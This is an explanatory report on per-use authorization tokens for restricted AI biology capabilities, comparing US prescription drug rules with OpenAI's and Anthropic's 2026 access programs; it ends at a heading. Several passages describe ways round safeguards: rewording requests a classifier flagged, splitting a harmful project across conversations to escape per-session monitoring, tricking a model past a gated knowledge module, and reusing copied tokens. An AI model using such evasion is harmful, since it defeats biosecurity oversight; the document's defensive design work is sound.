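# Per-use authorization for hazardous AI capabilities: evidence from prescription drug control

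## What a consumable authorization is

A consumable authorization is a permission that lapses after a fixed number of uses, often one. Train tickets and prescriptions without refills work this way. Most permissions in computing instead give standing access, which lets a person with an account or a key use the service any number of times until the permission expires or someone revokes it.

The difference has begun to matter for artificial intelligence. Developers now withhold some functions of their models from the general public because those functions could help someone cause severe harm. Such a function is a restricted capability, and many of the hardest cases are in biology. Vaccine researchers and others have good reasons to want the same functions, so developers give some users access and must decide on what terms. Those terms could work like a key or like a prescription. The United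 States has controlled dangerous medicines by prescription under a single federal law for more than fifty years, so its experience is the obvious place to look for evidence on how prescription-like terms would work.

### One prescription, start to finish

Suppose a surgeon decides that a patient recovering from an operation needs oxycodone, an opioid painkiller. Oxycodone is in Schedule II, the strictest US legal class for drugs with an accepted medical use. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the federal agency that polices such drugs, describes the required next steps in its *Pharmacist's Manual* (2022).

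The surgeon must personally judge whether the patient has a legitimate medical need, though an assistant may type the prescription. The surgeon then dates and signs it, on paper or electronically. The prescription must give the patient's name and address, the surgeon's name, address and DEA registration number, and the drug's name, strength, dosage form, quantity and directions for use. So the permission covers one person, one substance and one amount. The surgeon may prescribe by telephone only in an emergency, and must then provide a written prescription within seven days.

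The patient takes the prescription to a pharmacist, a second professional who decides whether to fill it. The pharmacist must judge whether it serves a legitimate medical purpose and whether a registered practitioner wrote it. Registration numbers follow a pattern of letters and digits that helps pharmacists spot forgeries. For example, the second letter is almost always the first letter of the prescriber's surname. Federal law sets no deadline for filling a Schedule II prescription, so the pharmacist must also establish that the patient still needs the drug.

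If nothing looks wrong, the pharmacist hands over the tablets and keeps the prescription in a separate Schedule II file for at least two years. The permission is now used up. Federal law forbids a refill, so a patient who is still in pain next month needs a new prescription, and the surgeon has to decide again whether to write one.

Filling the prescription uses up the right to one dispensing, which can include many tablets. Federal rules set no express limit on the quantity, although some states and many insurers stop at a 30-day supply, and nobody approves the individual doses. Making a permission single-use determines how often someone must decide again, while the amount each decision allows is a separate choice.

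The prescription works only once because somebody checks whether it has already been used, not because of anything about the paper itself. The same prescription can exist both as an electronic message and as a printout. A pharmacist who receives a paper version of a prescription that the surgeon first sent electronically has to find out whether anyone has already dispensed against the electronic one. If the electronic version went to another pharmacy, the pharmacist has to ask that pharmacy. One of the two versions then becomes void.

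Every scheme of this kind needs an issuer who grants the permission (the surgeon), a holder who may use it (the patient), a dispenser who checks it and releases what it covers (the pharmacist), and a record of how much of it the holder has used (the pharmacy's files). Without the record, a patient could present the same prescription at ten pharmacies.

### The law behind the prescription

The Controlled Substances Act, which Congress passed in 1970, replaced nearly all earlier federal drug-control law. *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) describes two competing aims, which are to let patients get the drugs they need and to protect the public from those same drugs when they enter the illicit market. Officials call this diversion, meaning that something lawfully released reaches a person or is used for a purpose that nobody authorized.

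The Act sorts drugs into five schedules by their medical use and their potential for abuse and dependence. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin and LSD, have no accepted medical use, and no one may prescribe them. Schedule II includes morphine, fentanyl and the stimulants prescribed for attention disorders. Drugs in Schedules III to V carry progressively less risk and have looser rules, and prescriptions for Schedule III and IV drugs can allow a limited number of refills. The DEA estimated in 2010 that 10% to 11% of all US prescriptions were for controlled substances. These controls therefore cover a small share of prescriptions, and the Schedule II ban on refills covers an even smaller share.

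The Act places the prescription within what the DEA calls a "closed system". Manufacturers, distributors, practitioners and pharmacies must register with the agency, with some exemptions, and must account for every transaction. Registration gives standing access. A pharmacy renews it every three years and in the meantime may serve any number of patients with valid prescriptions. Patients receive consumable authorizations, one dispensing at a time, and do not register. American drug law therefore gives standing access to a limited set of professionals whom inspectors can visit and prosecutors can charge, and per-use permission to the far larger number of patients.

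The prescriber is responsible for prescribing properly, and the pharmacist has what the regulations call a "corresponding responsibility". A pharmacist may refuse to fill a doubtful prescription. One who fills a prescription while deliberately ignoring a high probability that it has no legitimate medical purpose risks prosecution for a felony, and the DEA may revoke the pharmacy's registration. An AI company that both approved its users and ran the model would play both roles, and would lose this second check unless it deliberately built one in.

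### Rate limits and revocation

People who run online services already count uses, but usually to control how fast users make requests. A rate limit caps the number of requests in a given period, and when the period ends the allowance refills automatically, so the user never has to ask for more. A user with a limit of 100 requests a day can make 36,500 in a year without anyone reconsidering whether that user should have access. Rate limits are still useful because they slow down bulk copying. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), a proposal for protecting sensitive biological data that developers might use to train AI, includes them among the controls for its managed-access tier, along with audit logs, anomaly detection and a log of users' intent.

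Revocation ends access for good, but only if somebody acts. The DEA can suspend or revoke a pharmacy's registration only after finding one of five things: a materially false application, a drug-related felony conviction, the loss of a state license, conduct inconsistent with the public interest, or exclusion from certain federal health programs. The registration stays in force until someone notices the problem and gathers the evidence. With a consumable authorization, access stops if nobody acts.

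Computer scientists who study access control draw the same distinction in terms of logic. In ordinary logic, deriving B from "A" and "A implies B" leaves A available to use again. That suits standing access, because "Alice may open this file" stays true however often Alice opens it, but it doesn't suit a pass that works only once. *Verification of Robust Properties for Access Control Policies* (2026) gives the single-use token as an example of a permission that calls for linear logic, which drops or restricts the rules for duplicating and discarding premises, so that deriving B uses A up. The paper leaves such permissions to future work, as a pressing extension of its method, which suggests that the formal tools for checking them are less mature than those for ordinary access rules.

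### Why developers restrict some biology capabilities

A biological AI tool is a model built for biological data or design, such as one that predicts or designs proteins. General-purpose chatbots can also answer many biology questions. In both cases, the same function can serve protective and harmful uses. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives the example of tools that guide vaccine development by estimating how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Someone could use the same insight to help design a more harmful variant. A developer who removed the function would also take it away from vaccine researchers.

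Most of what these models do carries much less risk than that. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, grades capabilities by how useful they are for misuse, how accessible they are, and how bad the consequences could be. Its high tier includes capabilities that get around existing safeguards. One example is redesigning a gene or protein so that it no longer resembles a known threat, which could defeat screening based on resemblance. Another is an AI agent that carries out laboratory work, where the risk grows more with the agent's autonomy than with the sophistication of any one answer.

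*BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for testing whether models refuse the right biology questions, warns that excessive refusals burden scientists doing legitimate work, and favors giving different users different access. This is harder than refusing everyone. *BioTIER* notes that approved users can share their credentials, that institutions differ in how well they can monitor their own people, and that it is much easier to verify who someone is than what they intend.

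### Lapse or withdrawal

When is a permission that lapses by default better than one that someone must withdraw?

Suppose a holder uses a restricted capability 20 times a month and turns to a harmful purpose, and the issuer needs three months to notice and cut off access. Standing access would allow 60 harmful uses. A grant of five uses would allow at most five, provided the issuer would refuse the next request, but each honest holder working at the same pace would have to apply four times a month. In general, with u uses a month, d months to detection and n uses per grant, the number of harmful uses falls from u × d to at most n, as long as n is smaller than u × d, and each honest holder files u/n applications a month.

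Most of the protection comes from the issuer's ability to refuse the next request. An issuer who approves every renewal without review, or who learns nothing new between requests, adds paperwork without protection. Sometimes a single use may also be enough to do the damage, in which case limiting the number of uses doesn't help and protection depends entirely on the check before the first use.

Per-use grants could help with two of the problems in *BioTIER*. Someone who borrows or steals a credential gets only the uses left on it. Each new request also lets the issuer ask what that particular use is for, which a one-time identity check does not. It is much less clear whether people would answer honestly, or whether anyone could tell.

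### Has anyone tried it?

As of early December 2026, no AI developer or government appears to have adopted per-use grants for restricted model capabilities, and no detailed proposal for them in biology seems to exist. Developers' current programs approve organizations. For example, OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants to prove their identity and describe their proposed uses, but it does not tie approval to a single use.

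The published proposals mostly refine standing access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would sort AI systems into tiers and might require registration, identity checks and usage monitoring for the more capable systems in its middle tier. *Know Your Scientist* (2026) borrows from anti-money-laundering rules, under which banks verify customers before serving them and then monitor their transactions for suspicious patterns. Both proposals would give a developer better grounds for withdrawing access, but neither relies on access running out.

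The nearest thing to a consumable authorization comes from computer security. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) discusses how developers could give defenders privileged access to AI with strong hacking abilities, and suggests that access might last only until the defender finishes a specific job, such as finding and patching unknown flaws in one piece of software. That permission would lapse by default, as a prescription does. However, the defender could use the AI any number of times before then, and someone would have to decide when the job was done.

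Single-use approval exists in AI products, but with the roles reversed, so that the person is the issuer and the model is the holder. Cloudscape, a design system for software interfaces, advises designers to let people approve an AI agent's tool use for one call, for the current conversation or for all conversations. The guidance presents the broader approvals as a way to spare users repeated prompts, which are likely to be a problem in any scheme of frequent small permissions.

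The closest government case is an export order from June 2026. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an individually validated license before sharing two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, with any foreign national anywhere, as HEAL Security reported. The government was licensing access to a model, but the requirement depended on the recipient's nationality, regardless of the number or purpose of the uses. The order also in effect withdrew the models from everyone, because Anthropic disabled both for all its customers, Americans included, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The department dropped the requirement on June 30 after the company agreed to security commitments, The Next Web reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing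 the model’s return*, and access began to return the next day.

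## How access to restricted biology models is granted in 2026

Approval to use a restricted biology model usually goes to an organization, which then decides who on its staff may use it. OpenAI has described its approval process in detail for GPT-Rosalind, its series of models for drug discovery and other life sciences research.

OpenAI launched the GPT‑Rosalind series in April 2026 for US companies on its Enterprise contracts, with Amgen and Moderna among the early customers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In June it extended access to eligible organizations worldwide and, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*, offered a managed workspace to those without an Enterprise account. The models came out of research preview on September 11, but customers still need approval to use them.

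### What approval unlocks

An approved customer gets a model that is somewhat better at biology than OpenAI's public models and much less likely to refuse questions about it. GPT-Rosalind-5.5, released in June, is the company's general model GPT-5.5 with extra life sciences training. It scored 63.2% on a test built from real laboratory protocols, compared with 55.8% for GPT-5.5. The gains in medicinal chemistry (27.5% against 25.1%) and genomics (21.6% against 20.4%) were smaller.

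OpenAI also tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for skills that could help someone make a biological weapon. In one test, scientists wrote up 52 protocols from their own laboratory work, introduced subtle errors and asked the model to find and fix them. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of these risk evaluations, a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. It did worse on virology and biological threats than GPT-5.5 Pro, which runs with roughly ten times the computing budget. OpenAI treats both GPT-5.5 and GPT-Rosalind-5.5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, one level below "Critical".

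The bigger difference is in which questions the two models will answer. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 not to refuse sophisticated biology questions, and the *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) names trusted access as the "primary safeguard". The company still trained the model to refuse malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. OpenAI relies mainly on its choice of customers to prevent misuse in the large area of dual-use work between those requests and ordinary biology.

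The restricted models differ from the others largely in that they refuse fewer requests. A company can send one request to a permissive model and the next to a more restrictive one, so per-use control is technically possible, and OpenAI has no technical need to approve a whole organization at once.

### From application to first question

A vaccine company applies for access to GPT-Rosalind through a form. An employee authorized to represent the company signs in, verifies the organization, and describes its research and intended uses, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. OpenAI's *Request access* states that during the preview, the person who submitted the form also had to pass a government ID check.

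OpenAI then reviews whether the company has a legitimate mission, a credible use for the model, proper oversight of its research and the ability to control who has access. Applicants outside government also go through business verification and compliance screening, which should catch some impostors and shell companies. Government agencies have a separate route for approved work such as biodefense and public health preparedness. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* also extended trusted access to vetted developers of biodefense tools.

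If OpenAI approves access, a verified owner or administrator of the company's account must accept the terms, acknowledge the prices and authorize activation. The administrator then adds the approved scientists to a group and switches the model on for that group, leaving it off for everyone else. A person can hold several roles, and permission under any one of them is enough to use the model, so OpenAI tells administrators to review every role a user has.

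After that, a scientist can pick GPT-Rosalind from a menu and use it repeatedly without applying again. OpenAI's instructions give no expiration date for the approval.

University labs go through a similar process on a smaller scale. In October, OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduced a plan to give qualifying labs sponsored access. The principal investigator or another designated lead applies on behalf of the lab. Approval does not extend to other labs that share the same university email domain.

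A separate program, Trusted Access for Biology, covers OpenAI's general models. These have automated checks that can block an answer while the user waits. The forum user csernab, in *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, complained that even debugging code or summarizing results often brought up a notice suggesting that eligible researchers apply for Trusted Access. One complaint doesn't show how often this happens, but the notice shows how OpenAI directs people from the public service to the approval process. OpenAI also describes a special access program for select institutions, in which its models may give fuller answers on dual-use topics but still block content associated with weaponization.

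### What the customer promises

The terms of Trusted Access for Biology leave much of the supervision to the customer. In OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, applicants must declare that they have:

- misconduct policies and channels for reporting problems, such as anonymous reporting
- basic controls against insiders, such as periodic access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks
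- a named person who leads on insider threats and oversees use of the program

The customer must also report any suspected or actual unauthorized access, misuse or breach of the terms to OpenAI within 24 hours. This rule shortens the delay between the customer's suspicion and OpenAI's response, but not the time the customer takes to become suspicious, which could easily be longer.

GPT-Rosalind customers have similar duties. They must give access only to people with a legitimate need, train them, guard against insider threats, and revoke access when that need ends. They may not share credentials or build the model into a product for outsiders.

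OpenAI gives permission to an organization, whose administrator then gives permission to individual scientists. The administrator is a second decision-maker, like the pharmacist who fills a prescription. But the administrator works for the organization that wants access, and OpenAI's terms don't give them a pharmacist's independent legal duty to refuse. The organization does have money at stake, because it must cover OpenAI's costs if someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms and a third party brings a claim. The only exception is for government bodies that cannot legally agree to this.

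The terms also restrict a customer to the research in its approved application and require it to report material changes. However, the permitted categories include "biomedical research" and "computational biology". If an application were written that broadly, a scientist could move from one virus to a more dangerous one without leaving the category.

### Monitoring and revocation

For GPT-Rosalind-5.5, OpenAI chose not to use automated monitors that block unsafe answers in real time, although it uses them for its more widely available flagship models. If the model's training doesn't make it refuse an unsafe request, the answer reaches the user, and any action by OpenAI comes afterwards.

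OpenAI looks for signs of weapons work, malicious hacking, unauthorized access, and use that doesn't fit the customer's approved purpose. Its evidence includes results from automated classifiers, indicators from the account or organization, information from the customer and, where available, specialist review. Because legitimate research can look alarming out of context, reviewers consider the apparent purpose of the work as well as its risk.

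A harmful project can be harder to detect when someone splits it into harmless-looking questions and spreads them over many conversations. OpenAI's existing checks for customers whose data it does not retain work one session at a time. In August OpenAI began previewing Private Safety Processing, in which an AI agent looks for such patterns across conversations without showing the company the underlying data, according to The American Bazaar's *OpenAI unveils new safety system to prevent misuse of customer data* (2026). Only select customers had the system at that point.

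When OpenAI finds a problem with a GPT-Rosalind customer, it can ask for information, add monitoring, narrow the customer's access, require fixes to security or governance, or revoke access. Under the Trusted Access for Biology terms, it can suspend or end access at its sole discretion, without a refund. OpenAI has much more discretion than the DEA, which must establish one of five legal grounds to act against a pharmacy. A private company can therefore act faster on weak evidence, but only after it notices a problem.

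### The split into Research and Discovery

By November OpenAI had divided GPT-Rosalind into two tiers. The Discovery tier is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analyzing data and planning experiments. It uses the existing 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring than the Research tier. The Research tier is for frontier biology and includes the newer GPT-6 Rosalind Research, which only a limited set of approved organizations can use.

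OpenAI monitors the Discovery tier more strictly than the more sensitive Research tier, probably because organizations in the Research tier have passed a more demanding review and OpenAI trusts them more. A customer who wants to move up from Discovery needs further review and approval.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (October 30, 2026) still includes trust-based access among the safeguards and lists system safeguards alongside the model's own behavior. It also replaces June's tests of protein binding and DNA design with other tests, including a screen for coronavirus entry into cells. OpenAI chose not to use real-time blocking in the June release, before it gave each tier its own biological safeguards.

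OpenAI now decides separately about the organization, the tier, the model and the product. Access through its API needs its own approval, and API approval for one GPT-Rosalind model does not carry over to GPT-6 Rosalind. In Enterprise workspaces, GPT-6 Rosalind is off by default during a two-week preview, but an administrator can enable it for approved Research users. Once a customer has the necessary approvals, they still do not limit how many times the customer can use the model.

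### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is generally available and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organizations in biomedical research or cybersecurity can apply for access to Claude Mythos 5.2 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, November 2026). Anthropic also vets researchers through its Life Sciences Verification Program.

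Fable's safeguards include a classifier, which is software trained to recognize hazardous content. If the classifier flags a request, the system automatically passes that request to a less capable model, which answers instead of Fable.

When the classifier flags someone by mistake, falling back to a weaker model does less harm than blocking the request outright. A student with an innocent question about viruses still gets an answer, but for a vaccine researcher who needs the stronger model, a fallback can be nearly as bad as a refusal.

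The classifier evaluates each request separately, which is as close as either company comes to per-use control. But it bases its decision on the content, and a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack can send the same words. A flagged request also doesn't use up any allowance, so the user can reword the question and try again unless the company notices the repeated attempts and steps in. Anthropic may keep conversations with Mythos-class models for 30 days to help it investigate misuse, a policy that has unsettled some business customers with sensitive data.

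### Checking users or checking outputs

*Know Your Scientist*, the February 2026 proposal modeled on banking rules, argues that developers should put most of their effort into vetting people rather than examining what the model produces. It argues this because nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do from its sequence, so a filter cannot reliably tell a dangerous design from a useful one. Filters based on resemblance to known threats can also miss redesigned versions of them.

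The proposal has three tiers, which work as successive layers of protection:

1. Research institutions vouch for their own scientists and take responsibility for vetting them.
2. Software screens the model's outputs, comparing sequences with known ones and estimating their function.
3. The developer monitors behavior over time for activity that doesn't fit the research a user declared.

The argument about prediction is a good reason not to depend on filters alone, but a weaker reason to depend on institutions. *BioTIER* pointed out that institutions differ in how well they monitor their own people. The first layer would easily admit a scientist with a real post and a harmful plan, and it might exclude someone doing honest work outside any institution.

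The third layer also needs a declared purpose specific enough to compare with what the user does. Almost any biology fits "biomedical research", but it is noticeable when a scientist who declared a plan to improve the stability of one vaccine protein starts asking how a virus escapes immunity. Asking for a purpose with each grant would give monitors more information, provided that somebody compared the stated purposes with what users did.

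NTI's January 2026 framework also sorts access into tiers, with closer control for riskier tools. For example, a developer could leave a routine protein tool open to everyone but let only users it has vetted run a tool that predicts how readily a virus spreads. This saves honest users trouble where the danger is low, but the developer has to judge a tool's risk before knowing everything people will do with it.

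### When the rule depends on nationality

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered restrictions on foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationalities in real time, so it could not comply without also blocking Americans.

Vetting each organization would not have solved this. An American university or drug company employs people of many nationalities, and a developer that approves the employer learns little about any one of them. Even OpenAI's government ID check in the GPT-Rosalind preview applied to the person who submitted the form, while administrators at that person's company chose the other users.

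A per-use scheme would face the same difficulty if it checked nationality only when someone tried to use the model. It would work better if the issuer verified each holder's nationality beforehand and recorded it on the permission, much as a prescription carries the patient's name. The system would then only have to confirm that the person presenting the permission was its holder. Developers would have to collect identity documents from many more people, and many users might reasonably object.

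### What each arrangement approves

The arrangements differ in what receives approval and in how long that approval lasts.

| Arrangement | What receives approval | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | An organization or academic lab, whose administrators choose the users | Until OpenAI restricts or revokes it |
| Trusted Access for Biology | An organization, for the research in its application | Until OpenAI suspends or ends it |
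| Claude Mythos | An organization | Standing access, with no set number of uses |
| Claude Fable | Each request, through an automated check | One request |
| *Know Your Scientist* | A person, with an institution vouching for them | Standing access, subject to monitoring |
| June 2026 order | The sharing of a model with a foreign national | The life of the license |

None of these arrangements grants access for a single project and ends it when the project ends. Trusted Access for Biology comes closest because it ties access to described research, but that research can be broad and the access has no fixed end. Only Fable's check is limited to a single request, and it is also the one that does not require users to say who they are or what the work is for.

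## How a per-use authorization for a model would work

A per-use scheme could give vetted users tokens that a server accepts a set number of times and then refuses. Each token is a small digital record of what the user may do. Payment systems, web standards and software for controlling AI agents already use such tokens, and a scheme for biology could borrow most of its parts from them.

### The life of a token

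Suppose a scientist at a vaccine company wants an AI agent to use a restricted design tool to propose more stable versions of a viral surface protein. The scientist submits a request that names the tool and the protein, explains the purpose and estimates how many designs the work needs. A reviewer decides whether the request makes sense for this person and this project, and may approve it, ask a question or allow fewer designs. The reviewer could work for the developer or for an outside body such as a university's biosafety committee. An outside reviewer would keep approving the request separate from providing the tool, just as prescribing a drug is separate from dispensing it.

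After approval, the issuer's software writes the terms into a token and signs it by adding a code that only someone with the issuer's secret key could produce. If the scientist changed "200 designs" to "2,000", the signature would no longer match the terms.

To run the tool, the agent submits the token with its request. Like a pharmacist, the server that controls access to the tool checks the signature and expiry date, confirms that the token belongs to this scientist, and compares the request with the approved terms. If these checks pass and the token has not been used, the server cancels the token and runs the tool.

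The server then logs how the model was used. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends recording a biology agent's prompts, tool calls, outputs and experimental actions. If the log also includes the token's number, a reviewer can compare what the scientist did with what the scientist asked to do, and use that comparison when reviewing the next request.

The issuer can also cancel a token before anyone uses it, for example because the scientist has left the company.

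All of these checks have to happen outside the model. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions contain a signed token and a rule that high-risk tools require such a token. Because the model may not follow the rule, a separate program also inspects every high-risk call and blocks any that lacks a valid token. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) goes further by withholding all passwords and keys from the model, which can only propose actions. An attacker who tricks the model into proposing a harmful action therefore gains no authority to carry it out.

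### What the token contains

The token in *Insuring Every Action* covers one action by one agent. Its fields include an action number, a cap, an expiry time, the version of the policy that applied, and a hash of the exact action. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and it changes if the data changes. Another hash covers the information the approval was based on. If that information has changed by the time the agent acts, the token no longer works, and the system has to get a new approval, take a safer default action or escalate.

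A biology token would need similar fields, plus some for the person and the purpose:

| Field | Vaccine example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Token number | A long random number | Recognizing a second use |
| Holder | The scientist's public key | Stopping a thief from using it |
| Organization and project | The company's vaccine project | Grouping related requests |
| Tool and model version | The protein design tool | Keeping the approval to one capability |
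| Input | A hash of the protein's sequence | Preventing a switch to another protein |
| Purpose | "Improve stability for a vaccine" | Comparing the plan with the log |
| Limit | One task, 60 calls, 200 designs | Setting when the permission runs out |
| Expiry | Seven days | Ending forgotten permissions |
| Reviewer and policy version | Who approved it, under which rules | Tracing a bad decision |
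| Signature | The issuer's code | Detecting forgery or changes |

The input field is the most likely to annoy honest users, because a scientist who corrects a single letter in the sequence would change its hash and need a new token. The issuer could instead allow any sequence within a few changes of the approved one, but deciding how many changes are safe would require biological judgment.

### Stopping a second use

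Anyone can copy a digital token, and the copy's signature is as valid as the original's. Mittal and Thakkar (2026) point out in *Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* that a merchant who keeps no record cannot tell the second presentation of a payment token from the first. The server therefore needs a list of used token numbers. It can delete a number once that token has expired, because it rejects expired tokens anyway.

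The server must check the list and mark the token as spent in one indivisible step. Otherwise two copies that arrive at the same moment could both look unused and be accepted. In a test reported in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, the software rejected all 452 used tokens when they were resubmitted immediately. But the test ran in a single process, and the problem is harder for a large developer whose requests go to many servers. Those servers would need to share one list, or the developer could send each token to one designated server.

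The server should also cancel the token before it runs the tool. If it ran the tool first and then crashed, the holder could have both the answer and an unused token. The drawback of canceling first is that an honest scientist can lose a use if the server crashes.

A draft web standard by Schlesinger and Meunier (2026), *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Credit Tokens*, offers a way to handle this. The holder starts with a credential worth a number of credits. Spending any of them invalidates the whole credential, and the server sends back a new one with the remaining balance. Someone with 200 credits who spends one gets a credential worth 199. The server can keep a record of its reply and resend it if it goes missing. It can also end access at any point by withholding the next credential.

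Under this design, each credential allows only one request at a time, which makes it harder for several people to share a credential. The limit would also slow down an agent that would otherwise run many calls in parallel, unless the issuer gave it several credentials.

Agents raise another difficulty because they often give parts of a task to other agents. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes that a user sign a time-limited grant, with quotas, for one named agent. That agent could then give another agent a grant linked to its own. In Mittal and Thakkar's payment token design, the holder of a $50 token can turn it into a $20 token for a helper, and the helper cannot turn it back into a $50 token.

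This limits each helper but not necessarily the total. An agent with permission for 200 designs could give three helpers permission for 150 each, because each grant would be narrower than the original. To limit the total, the server has to subtract all the helpers' designs from the same 200.

### Tying the token to a person

Apple already uses single-use tokens in Apple Intelligence, the AI service built into its devices. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked out the process in *Too Private to Tell*. The device first proves that it is a genuine Apple product and receives a token that lasts for at least several days. It exchanges this token for batches of one-time tokens and uses one for each request to Apple's servers. It tries to keep about 50 one-time tokens in stock, and unused ones expire after about 12 hours.

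The one-time tokens worked for whoever held them. Zhou and colleagues copied tokens from one Mac to another and used them there, which counted against the victim's allowance. An attacker who had run out of requests could start again immediately. The victim could not cancel the stolen tokens and had to wait for them to expire. Apple's server code could also check the longer-lived token, but by default it let a request through even when that check failed. Apple has since released a fix.

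A thief who can keep stealing single-use tokens can keep using the service. The remedy is to tie each token to a secret that is hard to copy. For example, the scientist could have a small hardware key that never reveals the secret stored inside it. The token would identify that key, and the server would send a fresh random number for the key to sign before accepting the token. A copied token would then be useless without the hardware. Diversion would still be possible, because a scientist could lend the key to a colleague or pass on the results.

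### Tying the token to a purpose

A server can detect which tool someone runs but not why. Mittal and Thakkar give the example of two $50 payments to the same merchant, one to settle an invoice and one as a bribe, which no payment token can distinguish.

They deal with this by distinguishing what the token permits from what the issuer intends. For a purpose P, A(P) is the set of permitted operations and I(P) is the set of intended operations. The token is sound if it permits only intended operations (A(P) ⊆ I(P)) and complete if it permits all of them (I(P) ⊆ A(P)).

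For the vaccine scientist, I(P) might be "runs that make this protein more stable". If the tool can also redesign the protein to avoid immune recognition, a token that permits any use of the tool on that protein is unsound. If the scientist needs to test a related protein for comparison, a token that blocks the test is incomplete. An issuer can fix both problems by writing better terms. But an issuer can't tell, even from a token that matches I(P) exactly, what the scientist plans to do with the stable protein, and only people can judge that.

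Mittal and Thakkar also distinguish three levels of strength in enforcing a limit. With confinement, going beyond the limit is mathematically infeasible. With mediation, a trusted checker refuses requests that go beyond it. With accountability, the person can go beyond the limit, but the system identifies them afterwards. Access to a model on a developer's servers would depend mostly on mediation, because the model can answer a forbidden request and only the server's check prevents it. The scheme is therefore only as trustworthy as whoever runs the server, and it doesn't work for a model people can download and run themselves.

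### What counts as one use

A prescription covers one dispensing, which is easy to recognize. For an AI model, the issuer has to choose the unit.

Queries are the easiest unit to count, but users can pack several questions into one query, and a reviewer who sees only one question learns little about the user's work. Counting queries also works much better for a person typing questions than for an agent that sends hundreds.

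A single tool run is more concrete, since the reviewer can see exactly what will happen. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that a human authorize an agent's safety-critical actions beforehand. That is reasonable for rare actions, such as starting an experiment on laboratory equipment, but approving every call to a design tool that an agent uses all day would be exhausting.

If an authorization covers one task, such as "propose stable versions of this protein", the reviewer can judge the goal. The token also needs a cap on calls, because an agent could otherwise work on the same task indefinitely. Authorizing a whole project gives the reviewer the most context, but a project can last for years, so the permission starts to resemble standing access.

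The issuer could also limit the number of designs the user receives, much as a prescription limits the number of tablets. This would prevent someone from getting a million designs out of one approved run. It would do little for written advice, which has no obvious unit.

The choice greatly affects the amount of review work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 scientists in a laboratory each run 5 agent tasks a day, and each task makes 60 restricted calls. That comes to 100 tasks and 6,000 calls a day.

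If a reviewer spends 2 minutes on each call, the laboratory needs 200 hours of review a day, or 25 reviewers working eight-hour days, which is more reviewers than it has scientists. Approvals would also add 2 hours to each task, even if a reviewer were always free. If reviewers instead review each task as a whole and spend 15 minutes on it, the laboratory needs 25 hours of review a day, or just over three people.

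Reviewing whole tasks instead of single calls takes one-eighth of the time in total and gives the reviewer over seven times as long for each decision. But a mistaken approval releases up to 60 calls instead of one. Software could do much of the reviewing, which would make the reviewers' hours matter less, but it would also make mistakes.

For most work, the best unit to authorize is probably a task, with caps on the number of calls and designs. The issuer could still require separate approval for the few tool runs dangerous enough to justify the wait.

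### Wybitul's proposal

A scheme also needs a way to decide which requests require a token. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) suggests sorting a model's answers into categories and requiring users to prove something about themselves before they can see answers in the riskier categories.

In Wybitul's example, anyone can ask about basic biology. Protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR are a moderate risk, so users must verify their identity, which would cost less than $2 per person. Information about viral surface proteins is high risk and requires a biosafety certification. The system classifies each answer as the model produces it, then checks whether the user has the right credential. If the user lacks it, the system can refuse and name the missing credential. When the classification is uncertain, the system can let the model answer but log more and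 review the answer before the user sees it.

*BioTIER* could supply more detailed categories. It recommends that developers remove one group of topics from training data and refuse nearly everyone's requests about them. Another group would be open to verified scientists who work under institutional oversight, though topics involving especially dangerous pathogens would stay restricted even for many of those scientists.

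Wybitul considers several ways to classify answers. A developer could train a separate model for each level of access, which would be secure but expensive. It could instead use a separate classifier, as some developers already do, but a classifier weaker than the main model may miss things. Wybitul's own idea, which nobody has yet shown to work, is to train a model so that its virology knowledge sits in a separate module. Another program would detect when the module switched on and check the user's credentials. A user who tricked the model into leaving the module off would lose access to the knowledge in it.

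The best argument for the proposal is that it need not make anyone worse off. If a developer asks for credentials only where its model would otherwise refuse, legitimate users gain a way to get those answers and lose nothing. Requiring credentials for answers that users can now get without them would be a burden, though Wybitul expects it to be small. Wybitul estimated from the topics of one million conversations with Anthropic's Claude that only 0.85% concerned the biology of pathogens.

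That figure is an average over the general public, on Claude's free and Pro plans. For a virologist, the share could easily be most of the working day. This matters less in Wybitul's scheme, which gives standing access, so a user verifies once and can then ask any number of questions in that category. Under a per-use scheme, the same few people would bear some of the burden again with every grant.

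The two ideas fit together fairly well. Wybitul's categories could determine when someone needs a token, and credentials could determine who may apply for one. The token would add a stated purpose and a limit, which matter most when someone with real credentials has bad intentions.

### How often the reviewer would be wrong

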